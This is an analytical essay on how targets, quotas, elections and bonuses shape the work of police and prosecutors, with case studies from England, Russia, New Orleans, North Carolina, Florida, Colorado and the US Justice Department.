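In 2002 the British government set the police and other criminal justice agencies a target for "offences brought to justice". According to *Target practice*, an article on the criminalisation of children, the annual total was to rise from 1.025 million in 2002 to 1.25 million in 2007–08. An offence counted if it ended in a reprimand, a warning, a caution, a cannabis warning, a penalty notice, a charge or a summons. In the year to June 2007 the total reached 1.434 million. The article calls this a rise of 43 per cent, but the rise calculated from its own figures is 40 per cent.

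A murder charge and a cannabis warning each added one to the total. Transform Justice, a charity, argues that a blanket target of this kind encouraged police to go after the people easiest to catch, often teenagers. In CYP Now's *Are police picking on young people to meet targets?*, Tim Bateman, of the crime-reduction charity Nacro, explained that any extra numbers had to come from cases police might otherwise have handled informally, since they would have prosecuted the others anyway. These cases mostly involved minor offences and people with no record, such as children and especially girls.

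The figures broadly fit his account. Between 2003 and 2006, low-level offences by young people rose by 38.9 per cent and serious ones by 19 per cent, according to a Nacro analysis reported in CYP Now's *Government targets criminalise young people*. CYP Now's *Youth Justice News* reported that the criminal justice minister, Baroness Scotland, called the target a success and denied that it was to blame. The rise in serious offences suggests that something besides the target contributed, but low-level offences rose about twice as fast. A later analysis summarised by Webster, who writes about drugs and crime, found that the police response to the target was an important contributor to the rise in children entering the justice system for the first time between 2003–04 and 2006–07.

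The effect may have been fading by the end of that period. Rod Morgan, a former chairman of the Youth Justice Board, told the New Law Journal that police had been picking "low-hanging fruit" but that people increasingly recognised and resisted the problem. The number of children criminalised rose by only 2 per cent in 2006–07. The police had also passed the target by then, which probably eased the pressure.

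This is fairly good evidence that a target changed which offences police pursued, though it includes little about how they investigated them. But police got the same credit for a warning as for a charge or summons, and normally only a charge or summons takes a case to court. A warning given to a child could therefore count as a solved crime without any court testing the evidence.

### Russian police and last year's total

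According to the analysis site Re: Russia, superiors in Russia impose detection figures under what Russians call the "stick" system, and the courts' role is to confirm them. Paneyakh (2014), in *Faking performance together*, traces the bias towards prosecution and conviction to how the state evaluates police, prosecutors and judges. Officials need many defendants in routine cases to fill informal quotas, so they develop ways to select the "right" cases. In her account, the system would produce this bias even without corruption.

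The usual benchmark is the previous year's result, so a good year makes the next year's target harder to meet. *Performance evaluation of police officers as an incentive to cheat* (Travova, 2023) tested how this affects drug cases in Russia, where possession becomes a more serious crime above certain weights. If police recorded seizures honestly, the number of cases should change smoothly around those weights. According to a summary of the study by the University of Copenhagen (2023), there were fewer heroin cases than expected just below a threshold in 2013–14, and more than expected just above it. The most likely explanation is that officers added to the amounts, at least on paper.

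Travova's working paper, *Under Pressure?*, links this manipulation to the target. The number of serious drug crimes rose by 23 per cent in the month when a police station came close to its total for the previous year. A comparison of two drug control agencies with different evaluation systems also supported the link. Manipulation led to longer sentences and made pretrial detention more likely. The pressure seems to have altered the evidence itself, which case selection alone cannot do. The study shows that police made offences look more serious, but it doesn't establish how often they accused people who had no drugs.

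An acquittal is a failure for officials who have already reported the case as a success, so they have good reason to settle doubtful cases before trial. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) put the Russian acquittal rate at 0.36 per cent and described judges working closely with prosecutors and police to resolve cases before they reach court. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Guilty-oriented justice* (2023) found that the rate was highest in 2011, at 0.81 per cent, and that courts acquitted officials and law enforcers most often.

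The same article reports that the number of people taken to court each year fell by 40 per cent over 15 years. That could not have happened if every office had always matched its previous total, so the quotas must be flexible, at least when crime falls or the law changes.

### Rape cases cleared without an arrest

American reporters from Newsy, ProPublica and Reveal examined exceptional clearances in a project called "Case Cleared". They requested data from the 100 largest police jurisdictions and analysed more than 70,000 rape cases, according to Newsy's parent company, Scripps (2019). Almost half of the forces that responded had cleared more rape cases by exceptional means than by arrest.

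In Austin, Texas, police cleared 51 per cent of rape cases in 2016 but made arrests in only 17 per cent, Scripps reported. The gap was wider that year in Oakland, California, where police cleared 60 per cent of 341 felony sexual assault cases. East Bay Express' *Why Do Oakland Police Dismiss So Many Rape Cases?* reports arrests in 13 per cent of the cases, about 44, and exceptional clearances in 47 per cent, about 160. The criminologist Cassia Spohn said of such practices, "They are not solving crimes."

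A police department can have a high share of exceptional clearances without abusing the rule. Many complainants know the person they accuse, so police can often name and find a suspect, and some complainants then decide not to go on. The rule exists for such cases. But a detective who discourages a complainant, or stops returning her calls, can record her withdrawal as a circumstance outside police control. ProPublica's *Rape Clearance Data* gives only annual counts by type of clearance, so finding out how many cases failed the FBI's conditions would require reading the case files.

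Exceptional clearance is a problem for neutral investigation because police claim to have identified the offender and no court will test that claim. If they have the wrong person, they have stopped looking for the real offender. Scripps reported that after the project, the FBI began work on recommendations for more transparent reporting of how police close crimes.

### New Orleans in 2026

As of 12 August 2026, the New Orleans Police Department (NOPD) had a homicide clearance rate of 98 per cent for the year, up from 43 per cent in 2022. Wilkinson (2026), in *NOPD homicide clearance rate hits 98%, up from 43% in 2022*, reports police explanations for the change. In 2022 the city had 266 killings, and many detectives carried 15 or 16 cases each. Most now have three or four. Detectives also work daily with state and federal agencies, which helped with only a handful of cases a decade ago, and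 they credit greater trust among residents, who bring them tips. Cameras, DNA analysis and phone records have also provided new leads.

These are plausible reasons for better detection, and the national murder clearance rate also rose, from 48.5 per cent in 2022 to about 69 per cent. Jeff Asher, a crime analyst who recently reworked the city's public safety dashboards, attributes part of the improvement in New Orleans to a fall in the number of murders, which is the denominator of the rate. The figures are consistent with this, since clearances have fallen too. A rate of 43 per cent on 266 killings means about 114 clearances in 2022, whereas the 2026 figure implies 48 by mid-August, a pace of fewer than 80 a year.

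The 98 per cent also includes old cases. Police classified 49 of the year's killings as murders, and about two-thirds of those, roughly 33, had led to arrests. At least seven of the 48 clearances were for killings from earlier years. The other eight or so could be more old cases, exceptional clearances or cases in which police had a warrant but had not caught the suspect. Depending on what those eight were, police had cleared between 67 and 84 per cent of the murders committed in 2026.

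The department has counted warrants as clearances before. In March 2024 the NOPD (2024) announced a clearance rate of 72 per cent and listed 15 clearances by arrest and six by warrant. Seven of these 21 clearances were for cold cases. Its counts of that year's killings are inconsistent, but 21 clearances divided by its headline total of 29 murders gives 72 per cent. Without the cold cases, the rate would have been 48 per cent. A case whose suspect is still at large doesn't meet the FBI's rule for clearance by arrest, and if police don't know where the suspect is, it doesn't meet the rule for exceptional clearance either.

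Even the lower estimate for 2026 looks like a real improvement. The Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Orleans Parish Homicide* (2025), a count by a local watchdog, tracks each year's killings separately. By the end of July 2024, police had made arrests for 38 of that year's 90 homicides, or 42 per cent. By the same point in 2025, they had made arrests for 30 of 76, or 39 per cent. The 2025 arrest rate rises to 48 per cent without the 14 victims of the New Year's Day attack on Bourbon Street, whose killer died in a shoot-out with police. Those 14 deaths were legitimate exceptional clearances, and they raised the overall clearance rate for 2025 considerably. Two-thirds by mid-August 2026 is well above any of these figures, although the comparison is rough because the commission includes traffic deaths.

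More arrests could still mean hastier arrests. Andrew Waldron, who leads the homicide unit, told Wilkinson that a small number of people commit the city's killings, and that the department targets them and builds cases against them. Starting with a suspect and then looking for evidence saves time when the usual suspects are guilty, but it is risky when they are not. Waldron's detectives also meet the district attorney's homicide unit at least weekly. Prosecutors might use those meetings to ask about unchecked alibis, or they might become committed to the detectives' suspect earlier.

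Outcomes after arrest are mildly reassuring. Since August 2025 prosecutors had obtained indictments in 64 of 87 homicide cases, grand juries had refused in three, and about 20 were still under review. Indictments are a weak test of the arrests, because grand juries need only probable cause and usually hear only the prosecution's side. Convictions are a better test. The Metropolitan Crime Commission's *New Orleans crime cut in half over past two years, report says* shows that the share of violent felony arrests leading to a felony conviction rose from 17 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2024. If police had been making weaker arrests, that share would probably have fallen. But the rise only brought it back to roughly its 2019 level, and the figures end before the 98 per cent was reached.

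The rate also depends on which deaths police call murders. In July 2026 police found a man dead in a backyard with a belt around his neck and opened a homicide investigation. Detectives concluded that his death was an accident after surveillance footage showed him walking around with the belt on. They were right to follow the evidence, but their conclusion also avoided adding an unsolved fiftieth murder, which would have lowered the rate to 96 per cent. Reclassifying the death for convenience would have had the same effect on the figure.

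To tell whether police are getting better at solving killings or are closing cases more loosely, an outsider would need a list of the 48 clearances showing when each killing happened, whether police made an arrest, and the reason for any exceptional clearance. They would also need to follow the arrests through dismissals, acquittals and later exonerations, and have someone read a sample of files from 2022 and 2026. If lighter caseloads explain the improvement, the newer files should show more alibis checked and more alternative suspects ruled out, including after the arrest. If police are closing cases more loosely, more clearances should rest on warrants and exceptions, prosecutors should be dropping more cases for weak evidence, and the files should tend to show detectives' work stopping on the day of the arrest.

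## Elections of district attorneys

Voters elect the district attorney in all but a handful of states, so most American prosecutors work for someone who has to win elections. Most terms last four years, though *Prosecutor Politics* (Okafor, 2021) lists exceptions from two years in New Hampshire to eight in Tennessee. Local offices handle about 95 per cent of all criminal prosecutions, according to *Do Prosecutor Elections Impact Prosecutor Decision Making?* (Munir, 2024). The president appoints the chief federal prosecutors, so their careers don't depend on winning elections.

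### What voters can see

Voters can find out an office's conviction rate, the verdicts in a few notorious trials and whatever the candidates choose to advertise, but not how well anyone investigated a case. Trials make some of the evidence public, but most defendants plead guilty without one. Gold (2011) argues in *Promoting Democracy in Prosecution* that voters were meant to check prosecutors' decisions but lack the information to cast a meaningful vote. Candidates campaign on what is easy to count. Munir reports that when Deb Barra announced in 2019 that she was running for state attorney in Orlando, Florida, she cited her trial experience and the convictions she had won as qualifications.

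The mistakes that voters hear about are mostly cases of leniency. A newspaper can easily report that a suspect killed someone after prosecutors dropped a case against him, but when an innocent man pleads guilty to a burglary, the error may take years to emerge and often never does. The political scientists Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon made this point about elected judges in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004). Voters may care about both excessive and insufficient punishment, but they can observe insufficient punishment more easily, and a single apparent lapse can decide an election. Judges also care more about an election as it approaches, so the theory predicts that they become harsher over their terms. The same reasoning plausibly applies to district attorneys, whose decisions are even less visible.

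### Why careful voters might still reward convictions

In *Citizen Oversight and the Electoral Incentives of Criminal Prosecutors* (2002), Gordon and Huber model voters who dislike both wrongful convictions and seeing guilty people go free. Gordon and Huber conclude that when these voters know little about individual cases, they may still do best by re-electing prosecutors who win convictions.

This assumes that the prosecutor is unsure at the start whether a suspect is guilty, and can find out only by working on the case. Voters can't watch that work, so they need to reward something that a lazy prosecutor would find hard to produce.

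In a hypothetical office, the police bring prosecutors 100 suspects, 60 of them guilty and 40 innocent. Ten of the innocent suspects look guilty, and juries would convict eight of those ten unless someone found the evidence that clears them. Juries would acquit the other 30 innocent suspects. Further investigation would raise the share of guilty suspects whom juries convict from half to 90%.

| What the office does | People charged | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | Conviction rate |
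|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges everyone without investigating | 100 | 30 | 8 | 38% |
| Investigates and charges only the guilty | 60 | 54 | 0 | 90% |
| Investigates, but hides what clears the ten who look guilty and charges them too | 70 | 54 | 8 | 89% |

Voters who reward convictions give the lazy office in the first row a reason to behave like the careful office in the second. If it did, it would win 54 convictions instead of 38 and make fewer errors of both kinds. Voters who rewarded restraint would get worse results, because a prosecutor could please them by dropping every case without reading it.

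But the third office wins 62 convictions, and its conviction rate is almost the same as the careful office's. Voters who count convictions will prefer the third office, although it knew that eight of the people it convicted were innocent. The argument therefore works only if investigation reveals the truth and prosecutors gain nothing by concealing what they learn. Strict disclosure rules or a serious chance of being caught might ensure the second condition.

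In Rasmusen and colleagues' model of conviction rates, more effort always makes a conviction more likely, whereas in Gordon and Huber's model effort is valuable because it can reveal that a suspect is innocent. Because of these different assumptions, the models give opposite impressions of how electoral pressure affects the search for evidence.

*Prosecutor Quality, Witness Participation, Crime, and Reform* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2021) presents a later model, also with fairly hopeful conclusions about voters. In the model, a low-quality prosecutor causes more crime and more wrongful convictions. Citizens care about both because they know they might one day be victims, witnesses or falsely accused defendants. They judge the prosecutor by how cases end, and a majority votes for a challenger once its opinion of the incumbent falls low enough. This would work in real elections only if the way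 cases end showed how good the prosecutor was, but an innocent person's guilty plea looks much like anyone else's.

### More trials in North Carolina

The best-known evidence comes from North Carolina, where Bandyopadhyay and McCannon (2014), in *The effect of the election of prosecutors on criminal trials*, found that both the number and the proportion of convictions from jury trials rose when district attorneys faced re-election. Average punishments fell in both trials and plea bargains. Okafor puts the increase in the proportion of cases taken to trial at 10 per cent, with a further 15 per cent when the incumbent had a challenger.

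The lower averages can arise from moving cases between the two groups, without any leniency. Suppose an office usually takes two cases to trial, which bring sentences of ten and eight years, and settles three others for six, four and two years. The averages are nine years for trials and four for pleas. Before an election, the office also takes the six-year case to trial, and the defendant gets seven years. The trial average falls to 8.3 years and the plea average to three, although no sentence is shorter and one is longer.

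The same economists explained the pattern, and tested a consequence of it, in a second paper. Bandyopadhyay and McCannon (2015), in *Queuing Up For Justice*, describe a prosecutor who has three options for each case and compares what they are worth:

Trial: S(θ) − Cₜ + b

Plea bargain: P(θ) − Cₚ

Leave the case pending or dismiss it: 0

Here θ is again the strength of the evidence. S(θ) and P(θ) are the punishments the prosecutor expects from a trial and a plea, and Cₜ and Cₚ are the costs of each. The bonus b is the electoral value of being seen to win in court, which applies only when an election is near. Without the bonus, the prosecutor tries the strongest cases, plea-bargains the middling ones and does not pursue the weakest. The bonus makes some of the middling cases worth trying.

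Trials take longer than pleas, so an office on a fixed budget that tries more cases has less time for the rest. If a trial takes 50 hours and a plea five, moving one case from plea to trial uses the time needed for nine other pleas. The theory therefore predicts larger backlogs before elections. A rival theory, which the paper compares to Gordon and Huber's, is that elections make prosecutors work harder. In that case, an office that had been wasting resources should stop, and its backlog should shrink.

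In North Carolina districts where the incumbent faced a contested re-election, prosecutors handled fewer cases and the backlog grew faster. They also dismissed fewer cases, which agrees with an earlier study by Andrew Dyke (2007) based on records of individual cases. This is a real problem for the hopeful view of elections, but it doesn't settle the matter, because prosecutors who investigated each trial case more thoroughly would also get through fewer cases. We also can't tell from the dismissal figures whether the people who stayed in the backlog were innocent, guilty or simply waiting for a laboratory report.

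### Prison admissions from 1986 to 2006

Okafor covered a much larger part of the country, collecting data on the careers of more than 4,200 district attorneys in about 40 states over the two decades when American imprisonment rose most steeply. The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes in places holding an election with changes in places without one. Okafor follows each place year by year, so the study can also compare an election year with the years just before and after it.

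In election years, counties sent more people to prison per head of population and imposed more months of imprisonment. The increase in admissions was 0.85 standard deviations of the variation between district attorneys in the same state, comparable to moving from the middle of the state's range to the 80th percentile of harshness. For months of imprisonment, the increase was 0.62 standard deviations, comparable to moving from the middle to the 73rd percentile. Both effects are measured against the differences between district attorneys, so 0.85 does not mean 85 per cent more prisoners.

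Arrests and crime rates did not follow the same cycle, which makes it less likely that criminals or the police were responsible. The results also held when Okafor excluded elections held at the same time as those for sheriffs or mayors. The effect was larger in contested elections, in Republican counties and in the South, and it depended more on the county's politics than on the district attorney's. It also weakened over the period, as fewer Americans told pollsters that the courts were too lenient. These findings fit the idea that prosecutors were responding to voters.

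Part of the increase may be due to timing. A district attorney who rushes to finish cases before election day will produce a peak in the election year even if the four-year total stays the same. Defendants would still have reason to worry, since a rushed prosecutor has less time to check each case. But the study counts admissions and months without distinguishing wrongful convictions from correct ones.

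### Conflicting results from Florida

Studies of Florida disagree. Nadel, Scaggs and Bales (2017) found that state prison admissions followed the electoral cycle. A 2018 working paper by McCannon, which Munir cites, found fewer plea bargains before elections. Munir's own study found hardly any effect.

Munir used annual figures from Florida's 20 judicial circuits, each of which elects one chief prosecutor. From 2009 to 2013, prosecutors declined about 18 per cent of cases on average. That share did not differ significantly in election years, in years with a contested election, or in the two-year period ending with an election. The share of cases ending in a plea agreement, measured from 2008 to 2016, didn't differ significantly either. The share ending in a jury conviction was 1.52 percentage points lower in election years, a large drop from an average of about 4.3 per cent. The drop was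 smaller and not statistically significant on the other two measures of electoral pressure.

These results are weaker evidence of no effect than they first appear. The estimated change in declined cases in an election year was a fall of 2 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 4. All the circuits vote in the same years, and the figures on declined cases cover only one regular election, in 2012, so the election's effect can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed across Florida that year.

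The drop in jury trials needs similar care. In one circuit and year, jury convictions are recorded as 57 per cent of cases, against a median of 3.5 per cent. That figure may be an error, and it could distort the averages. Munir's calculation also has a separate term for races that the winner took with 60 per cent of the vote or less, so the fall of 1.52 points applies only to elections that weren't close. For close races, adding that term's estimate gives a rise of about 1.9 points. The estimate is too imprecise to rely on, but it is in the same direction as the North Carolina result.

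Munir suggests several reasons why Florida might differ. One is that its prosecutors fear interference from the state government. In 2017, after Aramis Ayala, a prosecutor in Orlando, announced that she would not seek the death penalty in any case, the state's Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not adopt such a policy. The ruling came after the period studied, so it can't explain much. A better explanation is that chief prosecutors depend on investigators and police officers, whose career goals may differ from theirs. Another is that voters pay so little attention that prosecutors see no need to change.

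The studies also measure different things in different periods. Prison admissions can rise without more trials if prosecutors insist on prison in their plea offers. Okafor found that the election effect was shrinking by 2006, and all of Munir's data are from later years. The pressure could plausibly have been strong in the 1980s, when candidates competed to seem tough, and weak in Florida 25 years later. In Munir's data, the prosecutor's party made more difference than election timing, with Republicans declining about 4.7 percentage points fewer cases than Democrats.

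### How often an incumbent has a challenger

An election puts little pressure on a prosecutor who knows nobody will run against them. In *Picking Prosecutors*, Hessick and Morse (2020) carried out the first national survey of local prosecutor elections and confirmed that incumbents rarely face a challenger and almost always win. They call uncontested elections the worst of both worlds. Such a prosecutor doesn't have to persuade voters or answer to a governor who could dismiss them.

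Florida seems to be more competitive than most places, yet Munir's averages imply that only about 25 of its 60 elections between 2008 and 2016 were contested. Other research Munir cites suggests that races in the largest districts have become more competitive. Since these districts handle far more cases, the share of defendants whose prosecutor faces real competition is probably higher than the share of prosecutors who face it.

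Incumbents may feel electoral pressure even when nobody runs against them. A district attorney may try to win trials, and advertise the wins, partly to deter challengers. If so, the effect would be spread over the whole term, and comparing election years with other years would miss it. But Okafor found larger effects in contested races, as did Bandyopadhyay and McCannon, which suggests that having an actual opponent matters a good deal.

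Many prosecutors never face a challenger, and other influences are likely to matter more to them than elections. Hessick, Morse and Pinnell conclude from their research on campaigns that most prosecutors look more like bureaucrats than politicians. They recommend adding bureaucratic accountability to political accountability, since finding more challengers would still leave some prosecutors unopposed.

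### Voters who reward restraint

Electoral pressure sometimes favours leniency. Philadelphia elected Larry Krasner in 2017 after he promised to send fewer people to prison, and re-elected him in 2021. Other prosecutors with similar programmes have lost their jobs. San Francisco recalled Chesa Boudin in 2022, and Los Angeles County replaced George Gascón in 2024. Munir notes that a deputy in Gascón's office who was running against him blamed residents' fears about safety on his failure to prosecute.

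Research on ordinary cases also finds that prosecutors follow local opinion, whether it is lenient or harsh. A 2014 study of Colorado by Michael Nelson, which Munir describes, found that prosecutors in liberal areas were more likely to dismiss drug charges than those in conservative areas. Okafor cites evidence that electing a Republican district attorney rather than a Democrat increased prison admissions over the next four years, mainly for drug offences. Hessick and colleagues describe campaign money as a moderating force so far, so it hasn't consistently pushed prosecutors towards harshness either.

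This means that elections push prosecutors toward whatever voters want, which matters for the theory but matters less for neutral investigation. A prosecutor who stops charging people with drug possession changes which cases the office brings, perhaps for good reasons, but doesn't make it any more likely that someone will check the alibi of a burglary suspect in the same city.

### Convictions that fail on appeal

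The studies described so far measure trials, pleas, dismissals or sentences, and none examines how anyone looked for evidence. *Prosecutor Elections, Mistakes, and Appeals* (McCannon, 2013) comes closest to measuring errors, using decisions by appeal courts in western New York. When a defendant appealed a felony conviction from the six months before a prosecutor's re-election, the court was 5.1 to 7.1 percentage points less likely to uphold the original decision in full.

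McCannon concludes that elections lead to wrongful convictions and inaccurate sentences. The finding partly supports this, because appeal judges, who had no stake in the prosecutor's campaign, found fault more often with convictions from the months before an election. However, an appeal court can change a sentence, or order a new trial because of a legal mistake, even if no one thinks the defendant is innocent. If prosecutors take weaker cases to trial before elections, as the North Carolina research suggests, more of those convictions would fail on appeal even if the investigations were no worse than usual. The study also leaves out almost everyone who pleaded guilty and did not appeal.

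Appeal courts are poorly placed to notice one-sided investigation because they work mainly from the trial record, which leaves out any witness nobody interviewed. Exonerations would be better evidence, but they are rare and often come many years after the election. Bowman and Gould, in *Prosecutorial Involvement in Exoneration*, study how the local court setting is related to prosecutors' willingness to help investigate wrongful convictions. Their study is about how prosecutors respond to past mistakes, which may have been made under a different district attorney.

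No study here measures whether prosecutors disclose less exculpatory evidence before elections, but there is at least one notorious case of a prosecutor withholding it while seeking election. In the spring of 2006, Mike Nifong, the appointed district attorney of Durham County, North Carolina, was running in a contested primary when a woman accused members of Duke University's lacrosse team of rape. Nifong secured indictments against three players. A private laboratory had found DNA from several unidentified men and none from any player, but its report omitted this, and for months Nifong did not tell the defence. The state's attorney general declared the three men innocent in 2007, and the State Bar disbarred Nifong. He might have acted the same way with no election to win, and one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

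McCannon and Wilson (2019) found that after the scandal, prosecutors across North Carolina became less willing to pursue people accused of sex offences, specifically during the election season. Publicity about a wrongful accusation had made excessive zeal look dangerous to a campaign. Some innocent suspects may have benefited, but some complainants with good cases probably lost out, since the strength of the evidence doesn't depend on the date of the next election.

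## Pay, promotion and quotas

District attorneys answer to voters, but their deputies, who handle most of the cases, answer to a boss who sets their pay, promotion prospects and sometimes the number of cases they must carry. Most of the evidence on these incentives is about which cases human prosecutors bring and how they settle them, and only a little is about the search for facts.

### Fees for convictions

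Nineteenth-century American governments often paid public prosecutors a fee for each defendant they convicted. In *Against the Profit Motive* (2013), the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo explains that lawmakers used such payments to get laws enforced against people who resisted them. The fees led prosecutors to pursue petty and technical offences that a sensible official would have let go, and the public came to distrust officers who profited from punishment. Legislatures gradually moved prosecutors to salaries, partly so that they could show restraint without losing income. Congress put US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors, on salaries in 1896.

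Suppose a prosecutor earns $10 for a conviction and nothing for a lost case. A case with a 30 per cent chance of success is then worth $3 to the prosecutor, who will bring it if it takes less than $3 worth of work. The seven losses expected in every ten such cases would lower a conviction rate, but they don't reduce the fees earned from the other three. The fee also discourages prosecutors from looking for exculpatory evidence, because finding a witness who clears the suspect removes any chance of earning the $10.

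### Bonuses in Colorado

In 2010, Carol Chambers, the district attorney of Colorado's Eighteenth Judicial District, began paying bonuses to felony prosecutors who won more than 70 per cent of their trials. According to the ABA Journal's *DA Offers Cash Rewards for Prosecutors Who Hit Conviction Goals*, the average bonus was $1,100 and two deputies received $3,000. Plea bargains and mistrials didn't count toward the rate, and Chambers exempted prosecutors assigned to complex trials.

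Chambers said it was hard to find performance standards for trial lawyers, and that this one set out what she expected of them without encouraging a particular outcome in any specific case. She also wanted to bring her district into line with others in the state. Her district's felony conviction rate was 69 per cent, about the same as in Denver and Adams counties.

Her claim about specific cases is hard to accept. A deputy who has won seven of ten trials has a conviction rate of exactly 70 per cent. Winning the eleventh raises the rate to 73 per cent and earns the bonus, while losing it lowers the rate to 64 per cent and earns nothing. The district's average was so close to the goal that many deputies were probably in a similar position. Luck would also decide many of the payments. A deputy with a 69 per cent chance of winning each of ten trials would beat the goal a little over a third of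 the time, without being any better than a colleague who missed it.

Public defenders worried that the bonuses would lead prosecutors to force cases to trial. Scott Storey, the district attorney of a neighbouring district, compared them to working on commission. According to *Prosecutor plea bargaining and conviction rate structure*, Joy and McMunigal (2011) conceded that such bonuses break none of the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, but argued that the profession should make them unethical.

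The scheme had one advantage for neutrality. Because it counted only verdicts, a deputy who discovered before trial that an alibi was true could drop the case without losing money. But the deputy could also get rid of a doubtful case by offering a lenient plea, which takes less work than checking the alibi.

Jeanine Pirro's federal office in Washington has rewarded prosecutors on vaguer terms. Penn, in *Pirro Doling Out $5,000 Bonuses as Senior Prosecutors Depart*, quotes a promise to keep rewarding "exemplary work". Without a published formula, prosecutors have no percentage to aim for. They will probably judge what the office considers exemplary by who gets the money.

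### What a plea is worth

Chambers gave pleas no credit. The laboratory experiment on plea bargaining described earlier tested what happens when a conviction rate does include them, and the paper's model helps to explain the result. Let p be the chance of conviction at trial and c the severity of the charge, and let w be the value of a plea conviction compared with a trial conviction. The prosecutor's expected rewards are:

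Plea bargain: w × punishment agreed

Trial: (p × c) − ((1 − p) × c) = (2p − 1) × c

The second line means that an acquittal takes away as much credit from the prosecutor as a conviction on the same charge would have added. If the defendant will accept the average punishment they can expect from a trial, p × c, the plea is worth more to the prosecutor whenever p is below 1 ÷ (2 − w). With no credit for pleas, trial is the better choice once the chance of winning passes one half. Half credit raises that threshold to two-thirds, and with full credit a trial is never worth more than a plea. This gives some theoretical support to the public defenders' fear about Chambers' bonuses.

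The model also predicts that as w rises, the prosecutor offers more lenient plea deals and the gap between the punishment under a plea and the punishment after a trial grows. This makes sense, since a prosecutor who gains more from a plea has more reason to make the offer hard to refuse.

In the experiment, participants playing prosecutors dealt with thefts of real money. A computer divided $10 between two partners, one of whom learned the division and could lie about it to take up to $3 from the other. The computer then accused 70 per cent of those who had stolen and 30 per cent of those who hadn't. The prosecutors knew the size of the alleged theft and the strength of the evidence, but not whether the accusation was true. Their decisions would set real fines in later sessions. As the model predicted, they set a larger trial penalty when pleas counted.

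A larger trial penalty gives innocent defendants a stronger reason to plead guilty. If half the people in the game stole, three in ten of those accused would be innocent. The experiment compares two ways of counting convictions, so it can't show how people would behave without a conviction bonus. Participants also played a second game with random bonuses, but always after the first, and the paper leaves out those results.

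### A minimum of 25 open matters

In July 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that the US Justice Department had begun to require every federal prosecutor to keep at least 25 matters open. The report, "DOJ Sets Case Quotas for Line Prosecutors in Push to Boost Stats", relied on four people familiar with the change. Securities Docket's *DOJ Sets "25 Open Matters" Quota for AUSAs* reproduces its opening. The deputy attorney general's office had told all 93 US attorneys about the threshold, with an emphasis on public safety and fraud. In November 2025 headquarters had also given the US attorneys' offices about two days to report their progress on five of the president's priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Demands Data Troves From US Attorneys on Trump Mandates* (2025).

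The ABA Journal's *DOJ sets case quotas for prosecutors to increase stats* reported that the department was still working on a formal policy but was already searching its case database for "disengaged" prosecutors. The law firm Troutman (2026) told clients that prosecutors who fell short might face a transfer. The Daily Beast reported that it was unclear what counted as an open matter or whether the department would allow exceptions.

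The department's spokesperson, Kiersten Pels, called 25 the bare minimum and said that hundreds of prosecutors routinely handled more than 100 matters. She denied that the policy would lead to bad cases and said it would cause unproductive prosecutors to leave. Mark Yancey, a former senior department official, replied that a single number could not suit every district and that prosecutors might feel pressure to bring cases without enough evidence. Above the Law, a legal news site, cited districts that cover Indian country or military bases, where the flow of cases differs.

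Pels's figures weaken the part of Yancey's objection about weak cases, because a prosecutor with 100 gun and drug cases doesn't need to bring a weak one to reach 25. But they support the rest of it, because the minimum will matter mostly to prosecutors working on a few complex fraud, corruption or national security investigations, each of which can take up all their time for months.

A volume quota also creates different incentives from a rate target. The table shows a prosecutor's options for one doubtful case and how each affects a trial conviction rate like the one Chambers used, an annual count of people charged, and a count of open matters. It assumes that an investigation counts as an open matter before anyone is charged.

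| What the prosecutor does | Trial conviction rate | Cases charged this year | Matters open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the case before charging | No change | No change | One fewer |
| Charges it and loses at trial | Falls | One more | One fewer when it ends |
| Charges it and settles for a lenient plea | No change | One more | One fewer when it ends |
| Leaves it open and does nothing | No change | No change | No change |

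A prosecutor judged by conviction rate has a reason to test a doubtful case early or drop it, because an acquittal would lower the rate. If the prosecutor has a quota for charges, the same case counts toward it even if the jury acquits. If the quota is for open matters, closing any matter lowers the prosecutor's count by one, even when the suspect is cleared.

The number of open matters also depends on how long each one lasts:

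Open matters = new matters per year × average time open, in years

A prosecutor who opens 50 matters a year and closes each in six months has 25 open on average, as does one who opens 25 a year and takes a year over each. The quota for open matters is therefore a poor measure of productivity, because the slower prosecutor meets it with half as many cases. It could also leave a suspect under investigation for months while nobody looks for evidence of guilt or innocence.

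When Andrew Tessman, a former federal prosecutor in West Virginia, joined his office in 2019, a supervisor told him on his first day to charge 30 cases a year. In *Why DOJ's Reported Return to Prosecutorial Quotas Will Fail*, Tessman (2026) recalls that younger colleagues believed their careers depended on the number and talked constantly about whether they would reach it. He argues that such pressure makes prosecutors more likely to charge weak cases and makes it harder for them to decline one. He writes that after the quota ended, morale improved and the office became more productive.

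This is one critic's recollection. Tessman says he ignored the quota himself, so he is inferring how it affected other people's charging decisions, and he doesn't describe a weak case that a colleague brought to reach 30. His observation that young colleagues in particular felt the pressure is more useful, because it is specific and he saw it first-hand.

Records of declined cases could test the critics' prediction about the new policy. If the quota makes prosecutors reluctant to drop weak cases, they should decline fewer for insufficient evidence. Comparing totals with 2025 would be misleading because that year was exceptional. ProPublica's *Trump’s DOJ Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration* found that the department closed nearly 11,000 cases without prosecution in February 2025 alone, as it moved resources to immigration. The previous monthly record since at least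 2004 was just over 6,500. A later fall in declined cases might therefore only mean that this surge in closures had ended.

### Which results lead to promotion

A prosecutor with no bonus or quota may still want a better job. Richard Boylan followed 570 US attorneys who served between 1969 and 2000, and nearly three in ten moved straight to another public position, according to his figures as reproduced in *Tipping the Scales?* (Nyhan and Rehavi, 2018). About 9 per cent became federal judges, another 9 per cent took a different appointed federal post, about 8 per cent became state judges or took appointed state or local posts, and 2 per cent won elected office.

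Boylan's *What Do Prosecutors Maximize?* (2005) found that longer prison sentences were associated with better careers for prosecutors, but conviction rates did not predict career success. This fits poorly with theories in which ambitious prosecutors simply maximise their conviction rate. Prosecutors who want long sentences still have a reason to seek convictions, preferably on serious charges, because they cannot win a sentence without one.

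Lower-ranking prosecutors may want trial experience instead. Boylan and Cheryl Long (2005) found that assistant US attorneys, who do most of the work in federal prosecutors' offices, took more cases to trial in districts where private law firms paid well, probably because trial experience helps a lawyer get a job at such a firm. A prosecutor who wants such a job gains that experience even if the jury acquits.

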